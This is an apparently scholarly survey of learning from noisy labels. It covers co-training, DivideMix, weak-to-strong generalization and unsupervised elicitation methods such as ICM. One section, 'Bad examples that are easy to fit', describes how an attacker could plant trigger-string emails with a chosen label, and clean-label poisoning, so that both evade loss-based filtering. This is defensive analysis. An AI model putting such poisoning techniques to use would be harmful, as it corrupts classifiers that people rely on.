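Kearns and Li's limit of ε/(1 + ε) on malicious noise applies to learners that have only the corrupted dataset. Exact knowledge of the inputs doesn't raise the limit. This follows from their construction by a short derivation, rather than from a separate theorem.

In that construction, filter A passes the bank notice, filter B blocks it, and one of them is perfect. The argument has three steps:

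- The input distribution is 95% invoices and 5% notices whichever filter is perfect. Giving it to the learner therefore adds no evidence for either.
- At the limiting noise rate, the corrupted dataset also has the same distribution in both cases, and so does the combination of dataset and input distribution.
- The learner's filter therefore blocks notices with the same probability, p, in both cases. If A is perfect, the learner fails with probability p. If B is perfect, it fails with probability 1 − p. One of these is at least one half.

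A learner can learn only the input distribution from clean unlabelled emails, even with an unlimited supply, so the limit holds for every semi-supervised method that outputs a fixed filter.

Knowing the usual distribution of inputs reveals the attack, because the corrupted dataset contains nearly twice as many bank notices as it should. The company then knows where it needs a trusted label. This check can't detect an attacker who only changes labels, because that leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged.

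### Two views of the same email

Unlabelled data can help more when each input has two separate descriptions, or views. Blum and Mitchell (1998) introduced co-training in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, with web pages as their example. One view of a page is the words on it, and the other is the words in the links that point to it. They assumed that either view would be enough to learn from, given sufficient labels. Co-training trains a separate learner on each view and uses each learner's predictions on unlabelled pages as training examples for the other.

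For email, the two views could be the text and the sender. Suppose the sender alone determines the class, and within each class the text is independent of the sender, so every spammer sends the same mix of messages. A weak classifier, trained on a few labels, looks only at the text and flags 40% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. If 40% of the mail is spam, the classifier gets 30% of emails wrong.

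The second learner treats these guesses as labels and looks for senders who match them. Because text and sender are independent within each class, the guesser's mistakes are spread evenly over the senders of that class. This is class-conditional noise, with a 60% flip rate for spam and a 10% flip rate for legitimate mail. The guesser therefore marks about 40% of the emails from each spam sender as spam, against about 10% from each legitimate sender. With a hundred emails per sender, a threshold of 25% is usually enough to separate the two groups. The learner needn't know the flip rates in advance, because it can estimate them from the highest and lowest shares of mail marked as spam among senders with plenty of mail.

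Blum and Mitchell proved a general version of this. If the views are independent within each class, and the rules for the second view are learnable under random label noise, a weak guesser and unlabelled data are enough to learn an accurate classifier. The guesser only has to flag spam more often than legitimate mail, which means that the two flip rates, a and b, add up to less than one. The number of unlabelled emails needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − a − b)², which is 11 in the email example and 10,000 if the flip rates add up to 0.99. Random errors in the original labels make the first guesser weaker, but the company can compensate with more unlabelled mail instead of more labels.

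Independence can even undo some poisoning. Suppose that 10% of spam imitates a certain bank, and that a fraudster has changed labels so that the guesser learns to pass all of these messages. Suppose also that the guesser used to flag them as often as other spam, and that every spammer sends them equally often. The share of "spam" guesses for each spam sender then falls from about 40% to about 36%. This is still well above the threshold, so the second learner blocks these senders. The first learner then learns from the second learner's predictions that the fake bank notices are spam.

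If all the fake notices come from one address, both views lead to the same error. The first learner guesses "spam" for 0% of the emails from that address, compared with 10% for a legitimate sender, so the address looks even safer than a legitimate one. The second learner treats the address as legitimate and returns the wrong labels to the first. Collecting more unlabelled emails only makes the estimate of 0% more precise.

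Blum and Mitchell reported that unlabelled examples could significantly improve classifiers on real web pages, even though the two views of a page are unlikely to be exactly independent. Ben-David and colleagues nevertheless count co-training among the methods whose assumptions are hard to verify. The company could test for independence by comparing how often the guesser misses trusted spam from each of several senders. If the rates differ widely, the views are not independent. The test can't reveal a problem with the fraudster's address unless the trusted set contains mail from it.

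## How much do deep noisy-label methods recover?

Methods that use clusters or second views help only if the inputs have them. Most deep-learning methods for noisy labels rely instead on the fact that a neural network usually fits correct labels before it memorises wrong ones.

Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, describe three stages of training. At first the network learns simple patterns, and its error on test images falls. Then it starts to fit the mislabelled training images, and the test error rises. Its predictions also become unstable. In one experiment, more than half of the correctly labelled training images were no longer classified consistently over eight epochs (passes through the training data). Finally the network memorises the labels, and its predictions settle.

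Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, separately tracked the network's predictions on mislabelled images. Early in training, the network assigned more and more of these images to their true classes, which it had learned from other images. Later it switched to predicting the wrong labels, until it classified almost none of the mislabelled images correctly.

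A likely reason is that correct labels reinforce one another. Thousands of cat images labelled "cat" all push the network in the same direction. A cat image labelled "truck" and a similar one labelled "frog" push it in different directions, so the network has to learn each as an exception.

Small-loss selection uses this to guess which labels are wrong. The usual loss for one example is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives the example's label. If a filter gives an email a 90% chance of being spam, the label "spam" has a loss of 0.1 and "legitimate" a loss of 2.3. After a short period of training, examples with a small loss are more likely to have correct labels. Co-teaching, a method from 2018, trains two networks at once. In every batch, each network picks the small-loss examples for the other to learn from, and the method discards the rest.

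### DivideMix, step by step

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) keeps the suspect examples but drops their labels, which turns the problem into semi-supervised learning. Two networks with different random initial weights first train on all the labels during a warm-up of 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100.

Before each later epoch, the method computes every training example's loss and fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses. The curve with the lower mean represents correct labels. The mixture gives each example a probability w that its loss belongs to this curve. Examples with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the others become unlabelled.

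Each network trains on the split computed from the other network's losses. A network that has memorised a wrong label gives it a small loss, so it would keep selecting that label if it trained on its own split. The other network has a different training history and may not have memorised that label.

The labels that survive the split are still not fully trusted. The method replaces each label y with

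w × y + (1 − w) × p

where p is now the network's own prediction for all the classes, averaged over two altered copies of the image. Suppose that an email has the label "spam", w is 0.7 and the network gives "spam" a probability of 0.4. The refined label is then 82% spam. Next, the method squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which sharpens the label to 95% spam. For a suspect example, it averages both networks' predictions and sharpens the result into a pseudo-label.

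Training then follows MixMatch, an existing semi-supervised method. It blends each image with another chosen at random from either group, and blends their labels in the same proportion. The training objective is the sum of three terms: the loss on blended images from the labelled group, a weight λ times the squared error on those from the suspect group, and a term that keeps the average prediction close to equal across classes. Without the third term, a network trained on very noisy labels could reduce its loss by giving every image the same class. At test time, the method averages the two networks' predictions.

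### Accuracy on CIFAR

The table shows the percentage of test images that each classifier got right in the experiments of Li and colleagues. "Peak" is the accuracy at the best epoch, and "final" is the average over the last ten epochs.

| Dataset and noise | Plain training, peak | Plain training, final | DivideMix, peak | DivideMix, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random, 20% | 86.8 | 82.7 | 96.1 | 95.7 |
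| CIFAR-10, random, 50% | 79.4 | 57.9 | 94.6 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10, random, 80% | 62.9 | 26.1 | 93.2 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random, 90% | 42.7 | 16.8 | 76.0 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10, flips to similar classes, 40% | 85.0 | 72.3 | 93.4 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-100, random, 20% | 62.0 | 61.8 | 77.3 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-100, random, 50% | 46.7 | 37.3 | 74.6 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-100, random, 80% | 19.9 | 8.8 | 60.2 | 59.6 |
| CIFAR-100, random, 90% | 10.1 | 3.5 | 31.5 | 31.0 |

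When random label noise on CIFAR-10 rises from 20% to 80%, DivideMix's accuracy falls by less than three percentage points. With plain training, accuracy falls by 57 points if measured at the final epoch and by 24 if measured at the best epoch.

Most of this gain comes from the basic idea of splitting the data and then applying semi-supervised learning. Li and colleagues also tested a simple version in which a single network splits its own data and trains with ordinary MixMatch. At 80% random noise on CIFAR-10, its final accuracy was 89.1%, only 3.8 points below the full method.

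The refinements matter more when the task is harder. On CIFAR-100 with 90% noise, the full method had a final accuracy of 31.0%, compared with 27.2% with a single network and 26.3% without label refinement. When 40% of labels flipped to a similar class on CIFAR-10, removing label refinement lowered the final accuracy from 92.1% to 86.3%.

The pseudo-labels contributed most under heavy random noise. Li and colleagues set λ to 150 for CIFAR-100 at noise rates of 50% and above, but to zero for CIFAR-10 with 20% random noise or with flips to similar classes. When λ is zero, the suspect images affect training only as blending partners and through the equal-shares term.

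### Why 90% noise is survivable

In these experiments, random noise at 90% means that a computer redraws 90% of the labels, choosing uniformly among all the classes. With ten classes, a tenth of the redrawn labels are right by luck. The true class therefore keeps

10% + 90%/10 = 19%

of the labels, while each of the other nine gets 9%. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so about 950 cats carry the label "cat", along with about 450 images from each other class. Cats are still the largest group under that label. In any large group of similar cat pictures, "cat" is also the most common label.

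If r is the share of labels redrawn and K is the number of classes, the true class gets 1 − r + r/K of the labels and each other class gets r/K. The true class therefore leads by 1 − r, which is positive at any noise rate below 100%, but as r rises the lead shrinks and a learner needs more data to detect it. On CIFAR-100 at 90% noise, the true class has 10.9% of the labels and each other class has 0.9%, a much better ratio than on CIFAR-10. But each class has only 500 images, so only about 55 have a correct label, and DivideMix classifies fewer than a third of the test images correctly.

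Some researchers redraw labels only from the wrong classes, so the same nominal noise rate leaves more labels wrong. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, 20% of the labels stay correct, compared with 28% when labels are redrawn from all ten classes. Li and colleagues report that DivideMix reaches 79.8% accuracy in the first version and 93.2% in the second. With 100 classes, the two versions are almost the same, and the results are also close, at 60.0% and 60.2%.

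Differences between repeated experiments can be larger than that. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) reran DivideMix for *SemiNLL* and got 94.8% on CIFAR-10 at 20% noise, about a point below the original, but only 43.3% on CIFAR-100 at 80%, some 16 points below. With 100 classes, the way labels are redrawn can't explain a gap this large, though a different choice of λ might. Their own variant, which splits each batch just before training on it instead of splitting the whole dataset once per epoch, reached 58.1%.

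Structured noise can destroy the information in labels at a much lower rate. If half of the cats are labeled "dog" and half of the dogs are labeled "cat", the two flip rates add up to one, so the labels no longer help to tell cats from dogs. Li and colleagues therefore stopped at 40%.

### Errors that people make

Real label errors follow neither pattern exactly. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N pair the original CIFAR images with labels from crowd workers. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports results for plain training on them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10N was 85.1% with labels combined from several workers, 78.8% with one worker's label per image, and 61.8% with the worst label any worker gave. Roughly 40% of the labels in the worst version are wrong. At the same noise rate, computer-generated errors that depend on the image reduced accuracy slightly more,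 to 57.9%. The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 49.7% with human labels, also about 40% wrong, and 41.9% with generated ones.

Human labeling errors are therefore not always worse for a plain network, but they seem harder to repair. On the shopping images of Clothing1M, DivideMix raised accuracy from 69.2% to 74.8%, which removed about 18% of the classifier's errors. On CIFAR-10 with 80% random noise, it removed about 90%. Closed-loop correction reached 78.2% on Clothing1M with the help of some trusted images, so DivideMix had left some recoverable errors.

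Images collected from the web often belong to none of the classes. Fooladgar, To and colleagues (2023), in *Manifold DivideMix*, cite an inspection of samples from WebVision, a set of 2.4 million images found by searching for 1,000 category names. About 70% of the sampled images had the right label, 5% belonged to another of the categories, and 25% belonged to none. Relabelling can repair at most the 5%, because every possible pseudo-label is wrong for the 25%. DivideMix still reached 77.3% accuracy on the first 50 categories, against 65.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

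On other web images, the pseudo-labels brought no visible benefit. Sun and colleagues compare methods on three sets of photographs, of aircraft, birds and cars, each divided into a hundred or more types. Plain training averaged 61.9% accuracy over the three sets. DivideMix, which pseudo-labels suspect images, and Co-teaching, which discards them, both averaged 80.4%. On birds, Co-teaching scored two points higher than DivideMix.

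In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on seven medical image datasets, three of which contain real clinical label errors. They concluded that current methods are inadequate at high noise rates and for real errors.

### Where small losses mislead

A small loss shows only that a label is easy to fit, and wrong labels can be easier to fit than correct ones. The careless staff mislabelled 500 of the 625 newsletters as spam, so a network would probably learn early that newsletters are spam. If it gives every newsletter an 80% chance of being spam, the wrong labels have a loss of 0.2 and the 125 correct ones a loss of 1.6. Small-loss selection would then keep the wrong labels and drop the correct ones. DivideMix would give those 125 emails the pseudo-label "spam", leaving all 625 newsletters mislabelled.

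Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, call such examples "easy-but-noisy" and their opposites "hard-but-clean". They warn that both kinds can start a loop in which a network trains on its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them. Wang and colleagues describe the same loop in selection, where a mislabeled example enters the reliable group, the network fits the wrong label, and the example's loss falls, which keeps it in the group.

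When labels were flipped only to similar classes, the network quickly fitted these consistent errors during DivideMix's warm-up. Most losses fell to nearly zero, so the mixture model could no longer use them to separate correct labels from wrong ones. Li and colleagues added a penalty for confident predictions during the warm-up, which spread the losses out again.

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* tested this weakness more directly. It used a pool of classifiers to label images that had been degraded by a known amount, for example by reducing the contrast. A low-contrast dog resembles a black cat, so "cat" becomes a plausible mistake. DivideMix and Co-teaching failed on some of these datasets in ways they did not when unreliable labellers produced a similar share of errors.

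A network learns common and easy classes first, so correctly labelled examples from a rare or difficult class can have large losses for many epochs. Fooladgar and colleagues note that selecting low-loss examples therefore favours easy classes, especially early in training. Ma and colleagues found that unequal class sizes affected the methods that select examples. DivideMix's equal-shares term may add to the problem, because it suits CIFAR, where all classes are the same size, but not a hospital dataset where most patients are healthy.

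As a remedy, Sun et al. and Ma et al. both set a separate threshold for each class, which gives a rare class a fairer chance of keeping its labels. This would not help the newsletters, because they are a small part of a large class and their wrong labels would easily pass the threshold for "spam".

The direction of an error can matter as well. *Noise-Adaptive Regularization for Robust Multi-Label Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Burgert, Henkel and Demir, 2026) studies satellite images that may show forest, water and farmland at once. A missing label does more damage than a superfluous one because most classes are absent from most images, so a class wrongly marked as absent looks like the normal case. The method keeps label entries that the network's prediction supports, ignores doubtful ones and flips those that the prediction strongly contradicts. It helped most when labels were missing.

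### Neighbours and pretrained features

Recent methods use evidence beyond an example's own loss. Sun and colleagues score how well the network's prediction agrees with the label, on a scale from 0 to 1. An example counts as correctly labelled if its score is above the threshold for its class, or if its ten nearest neighbours all share its label and their average score is above that threshold. The second test allows a cat picture that is hard to classify to keep its label when its neighbours are easier cat pictures.

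Their method also looks for images that belong to no class. It makes two altered copies of each suspect image and compares the network's predictions for them. If the predictions differ widely, it treats the image as belonging to no class and trains the network only on which class is least likely. Other suspect images receive a pseudo-label concentrated on the few most probable classes.

With a small seven-layer network on CIFAR-100, this method reached 43.5% accuracy at 80% random noise, against 35.2% for the next best method and 4.4% for plain training. When 40% of labels were flipped to similar classes, it reached 61.6%, only 0.4 points above the next best. Neighbours help a lot when wrong labels are scattered at random, because a wrong label then rarely matches the labels around it.

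Neighbours help less when errors are concentrated among similar inputs. If 80% of newsletters are mislabelled at random and each newsletter's ten nearest neighbours are also newsletters, the chance that all ten share the wrong label is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, while the chance that all ten have the correct label is about one in ten million. The neighbour rule could therefore accept some wrong labels but almost no correct ones. Nguyen and colleagues add that neighbours are unreliable near the boundary between two classes, where similar inputs may rightly have different labels.

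Self-supervised pretraining learns features without using labels, so wrong labels can't affect this stage. The network learns to give similar internal descriptions to two altered copies of the same image and different descriptions to different images. The C2D method does this before running DivideMix. According to Burgert and colleagues, this reduces memorisation during the warm-up and makes correct and wrong labels easier to separate. In results that Sun and colleagues collected on the 50 WebVision categories, C2D raised DivideMix's accuracy from 76.3% to 79.4% with the same type of network. Sun and colleagues' own method, which trains features in a similar way alongside the classifier, reached 82.3%.

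Pretraining can also bring in trusted labels from another dataset. The networks for Clothing1M and for the aircraft, birds and cars were all pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of images with human-checked labels. Their results measure how well a method does with noisy labels plus good features, which is common in practice but easier than starting from noisy data alone.

Nguyen and colleagues relabel more cautiously than many methods, which change labels during the early epochs, when predictions still fluctuate. Their method estimates a noise matrix, trains a network that takes this matrix into account, and blends the predictions with the original labels only after the loss has settled. It then repeats the process. They tested it mainly on errors made by automatic labelling tools. On average it removed about a quarter of the wrong labels, so a dataset with 20% errors would still have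 about 15%. They report that it beat earlier correction methods.

### Tuning without clean labels

Someone with a new noisy dataset must choose settings such as λ and decide when to stop training. A clean validation set makes both easy, but it is itself a trusted set. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) points out that the only validation set available is typically as noisy as the training data. Published comparisons often assume cleaner validation data. *AlleNoise* (2024), a benchmark of product descriptions with real label errors, tuned each method on the validation examples known to be correctly labelled. *crowd-hpo* (2025) reviewed experiments on crowd-labelled data and found none that tuned settings systematically on noisy validation labels.

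DivideMix is nearly as accurate at the last epoch as at its best one, with a gap of at most 1.3 points in the table. For methods that do need to stop early, Yuan and colleagues offer a rule that uses no validation data. After each epoch, it counts the training images whose predicted class has changed. The count falls while the network learns simple patterns and rises when it begins to fit wrong labels, so training stops at the first low point.

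Choosing λ is harder without clean labels. Li and colleagues chose it separately for each noise setting, using a small validation set, and the values ranged from 0 to 150.

Noisy validation labels can be enough to choose between two classifiers if the errors are random, because the more accurate one still agrees with more of the labels on average, as in Angluin and Laird's analysis. But the gap between them is multiplied by 1 − r, where r is again the share of labels redrawn. At 90% noise, a two-point difference in accuracy becomes a 0.2-point difference in agreement. With 5,000 validation images, chance typically moves each measured rate by about half a point, so only large differences in accuracy would show.

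*Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) reports a label-correction experiment on CIFAR-10 in which a noisy validation set worked better for tuning than 1,000 extra clean images, the usual number in earlier studies, and about as well as 1,500 to 3,000. A large noisy set can thus replace a small clean one, so DivideMix would probably keep its gains under random noise if it were tuned on noisy data, at least when the noise is not extreme.

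But if the errors are concentrated and the validation labels come from the same careless staff, tuning favours the settings that preserve their mistake about newsletters.

### Bad examples that are easy to fit

The errors in all these benchmarks come from chance, confusion or poor images, but an attacker can choose errors that a network learns early. Suppose a fraudster plants 500 emails that all contain the same forty-character string and the label "legitimate". The string predicts the label perfectly, so a network is likely to learn it during the warm-up, and the losses on the planted emails fall close to zero. DivideMix would then place them in the reliable group. Its second network wouldn't help, because both networks learn from the same string. Some researchers split training data to defend against backdoors, but they can't treat a small loss as a sign that an example is trustworthy.

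Comparing each email's label with those of its neighbours would also miss the planted emails if the string makes them resemble one another, since they all have the same label. Under clean-label poisoning, even a perfect detector of wrong labels would miss the planted examples, because their labels are correct.

A method's high tolerance of random noise doesn't tell us how many planted examples it can withstand. At 90% random noise, the true class is still the most common label for every kind of image, by ten percentage points. An attacker, however, can put all the planted examples into one rare kind of input, where they outnumber the few genuine ones.

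## When can a model become more accurate than the labels it was trained on?

Because the errors were random, DivideMix could learn from labels that were mostly wrong. But many labels now come from another program, such as a keyword rule, an old filter or a language model. Researchers call this program the teacher, and the model that learns from its labels the student. Students often become more accurate than their teachers, even though a teacher usually makes the same mistake on the same input and a student could learn to reproduce every mistake. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses expansion to explain when students outperform their teachers.

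### Why mistakes can be costly to copy

Suppose an old filter labels the company's spam and passes one fake invoice because of its unusual wording. Most paraphrases of the invoice use more common words, and the filter labels those correctly. A student model trained on these labels that gives the same answer to an email and its paraphrases can copy the filter's mistake only by getting the paraphrases wrong too. Training penalises each disagreement with the filter, so the student fits the labels best by disagreeing about the one odd invoice.

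To turn this into a bound, Lang and colleagues look at one true class at a time. For spam, the quantities are:

- β, the share of spam that the teacher mislabels, which must be below one half
- D, the share of spam on which student and teacher disagree
- E, the share of spam that the student gets wrong
- n, the share of spam with at least one neighbour to which the student gives a different answer
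- c, the amount of expansion

Neighbours are inputs that count as similar, such as paraphrases of the same text. The student can disagree with the teacher by correcting a mistake or by making a new one. If it corrects a share r of the teacher's mistakes, then

E = D + β(1 − 2r)

because a corrected mistake counts as a disagreement but not as an error, while a copied mistake counts as an error but not as a disagreement.

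Expansion puts a lower limit on r that depends on s, the share of correctly labelled spam that a student also classifies correctly and whose neighbours get the same answer. For every candidate student with s above some minimum q, where q is below ¾(1 − 2β), the neighbours of these emails must include more than a share c × s of the mislabelled spam. The student classifies these mislabelled neighbours correctly, because they are spam too and get the same answer, so r is at least c × s.

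The theorem also requires the student to fit the labels fairly well. The share of spam on which it disagrees with the teacher or treats neighbours differently must be at most (1 − β + 3cβ)/4. For a student that treats all neighbours alike, this means that s is at least 3/4 and r at least 3c/4. Putting that into the formula for E, and adding a term for spam whose neighbours get different answers, gives the bound:

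E ≤ D + β(1 − 3c/2) + n × 2β/(1 − 2β)

With c = 0 and n = 0, the bound is D + β, which holds for any student. The larger c is, the more of the teacher's mistakes the student must have corrected.

Lang and colleagues tried this on film reviews from the website IMDb. Their teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared in it more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier that used features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. The rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews that it covered, the student disagreed with it on up to 12% of them, and the estimate of c was 0.85. Ignoring the last term, the bound is

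0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.27) ≈ 9%

A tighter version of the theorem bounds the student's error at 5%. In the worst of five training runs, the student got 4% wrong, so it had corrected most of the teacher's mistakes. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and c was only 0.50. The tighter bound there was 37%, which does not guarantee any improvement, and the student's worst error was 35%.

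The agreement between bounds and errors is encouraging, but the measurement was rough. Finding the student with the lowest expansion is computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues took the lowest value among five trained classifiers, and another classifier may have a lower one. They also needed the true labels, which a company with only a teacher's labels doesn't have.

The argument goes back to *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, by Wei and colleagues (2020). Their version requires the mislabelled inputs to have enough correctly labelled neighbours, so expansion in that direction must exceed β/(1 − β). For the positive reviews, this threshold is 0.49, but the measured value was only 0.32. Wei and colleagues also assumed that, for most inputs, the student gives the same answer to every neighbour. Lang and colleagues proved a version in which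 the student only has to give the same answer to most neighbours, a condition that ordinary training is more likely to meet.

### Inputs that the teacher skipped

The keyword rule labelled only 6% of the reviews. A student model that corrects wrong labels within that 6% may still be useless on the rest, so Lang and colleagues treat the extension to unlabelled inputs as a separate effect with its own bound. This bound requires the unlabelled inputs to have both correctly and wrongly labelled neighbours, in roughly the right proportions. Co-training with independent views is the special case with c = 1.

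On the unlabeled reviews, the student correctly classified an average of 86% of the negative ones and 75% of the positive ones. Its overall accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on correct labels. The bounds allowed error rates of up to 37% on negative reviews and 33% on positive ones, and the error rates in the worst runs were 16% and 29%, respectively.

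A student model can label examples that a rule skipped without improving much on the labels the rule provided. On positive reviews that the rule had labeled, the student was right 69% of the time, against 67% for the rule, yet it classified three quarters of those the rule had skipped.

### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Lang and colleagues also trained a student that only counts words. It put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and no weight on any other word. These weights fit the labels perfectly, so the student was exactly as accurate as the rule on the reviews the rule covered. It classified every other review as negative, so its overall accuracy was 50.1%. The same kind of classifier reached 84.9% when trained on correct labels, so word counts contain plenty of information about whether a review is positive. The student did not use that information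 because the teacher's rule was an easier way to fit the labels.

The theorem does not apply to this student, because a paraphrase that drops the word "incredible" can change its answer from positive to negative. Expansion is a property of the inputs together with a set of candidate students, and it corrects mistakes only when the student gives neighbouring inputs the same answer, which an ordinary training objective doesn't enforce.

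A model can also learn a labeller's consistent bias. Suppose an employee marks every email with an unsubscribe link as spam, including 1,250 legitimate newsletters. A filter that learns "link means spam" matches the labels on all 1,250 newsletters, while a perfect filter matches none of them. Labelling more emails the same way only adds evidence for the wrong rule.

The bound also applies if the 625 newsletters, 500 of which the careless staff mislabelled, have no neighbours in other mail. A filter that blocks all newsletters still gets 5,375 of the 5,500 correctly labelled legitimate emails right. None of those 5,375 is a neighbour of a mislabelled newsletter, so c is zero. The filter disagrees with the labels on 125 of the 6,000 legitimate emails, and the staff mislabelled 500, so the bound is 625/6,000, or 10.4%. This is also the filter's actual error on legitimate mail.

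### Weak teachers and strong students

Language models already have useful features before fine-tuning, which should make a teacher's mistakes harder to copy. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). To study whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, they used small models as stand-ins for people.

They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and let it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a larger model on the small model's labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. They reported the share of the gap that the student recovered:

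(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. The models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

On 22 language benchmarks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the weakest teachers but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were similar in size. Results were worst in reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% on this task and almost never more than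 20%.

Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. Semi-supervised learning uses a closely related term. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the added term raised typical recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%, though on some benchmarks it made little difference or did harm. Passing the labels through models of intermediate size helped on chess, but brought only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling.

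The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. They must have done so, because they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all of the training data once. Using correct labels to stop training at the best moment would have raised recovery on the language tasks by 15 percentage points. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting another model's errors from limited data. In early experiments with different kinds of errors, those that were harder to imitate led to better students.

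These results may overstate how well the method works. The students' pretraining text already contained human answers to similar questions, which were better supervision than their teachers could give. A small model's errors may also be harder to imitate than a person's. Burns and colleagues expect future models to represent human judgment well internally, which would make human bias easier to learn.

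Later work has tried to remove the worst labels before training. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, had a teacher answer each mathematics question ten times and kept only the questions on which enough answers agreed. They fine-tuned a student on these questions, then had it answer the discarded ones and again kept only consistent answers. Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the strong model on both sets. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with the share of the gap recovered in brackets.

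| Teacher and student | All of the teacher's labels | Consistent answers only | With discarded questions added back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B | 75.2% (7%) | 80.3% (99%) | 81.5% (121%) |
| DeepSeek, 7B to 67B | 62.4% (51%) | 71.1% (83%) | 72.9% (90%) |

A recovery of 121% means that the student did better than the ceiling, which is the same model trained on correct labels. The margin was only about one point, because the Llama teacher was only about 5.6 points below the ceiling. The 90% recovery for DeepSeek is more impressive, because the gap there was about 27 points. Both figures are the best results across several filter settings.

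Stricter filtering made the labels more accurate but eventually made the student worse. In MATH, a harder collection, it lowered the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and reduced the share of questions about counting and probability from 10.8% to 4.3%. The filter also keeps a wrong answer if a systematic error makes the teacher give that same answer all ten times.

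Theoretical work supports the same limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) bounds the student's error in terms of the teacher's accuracy and calibration, which is how well the teacher's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The paper also recommends against training the student for long on the teacher's labels, because the student then learns to fit the errors in them.

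### Using no labels at all

If a pretrained model already knows which answers are right, it may not need a teacher. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and other colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for this knowledge inside the model. It takes a question such as "Is this email spam?" and adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. After subtracting the average effect of each word, a simple linear classifier called a probe reads the model's internal activations and gives each copy a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋. Training minimises

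(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, since exactly one answer is right. The second pushes one of them towards zero, which keeps the probe from assigning 50% to both answers every time.

The formula uses no labels, so nothing in it refers to truth. Any property that one copy has and the other lacks can satisfy it. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method could learn whether an answer agreed with a character in the prompt. The formula also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", just as clustering emails doesn't name the clusters.

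Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask for more than agreement between two copies. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a complete set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. The score of a set of labels is

a × (sum over examples of log P(label, given all the other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions)

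where P is the model's own probability and a is a weight, initially 50. The first part is high if the labels seem to follow a single concept that the model knows. It can also be high if every label is the same, which is why the second part counts contradictions. When the task is to compare two answers, for example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true.

Trying every set of labels is impossible, so ICM improves one set step by step:

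1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labelled, and chooses the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent alternatives and picks the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks.

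The last step lets the search escape a poor early set of labels. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the start, but about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels. The table compares these models' accuracy with that of the same models trained on labels from people or benchmarks, and on labels from the commercial model GPT-4o.

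| Task | Human or benchmark labels | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog authors is male | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The Alpaca labels came from one crowd worker per example, so they contained mistakes. On the other tasks, the comparison labels were correct, and ICM came within about one point of them. Human annotators scored only 60% on the blog task.

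Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about the same as one trained with production-grade human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another reward model scored both assistants, so the comparison depends on how that model rates responses.

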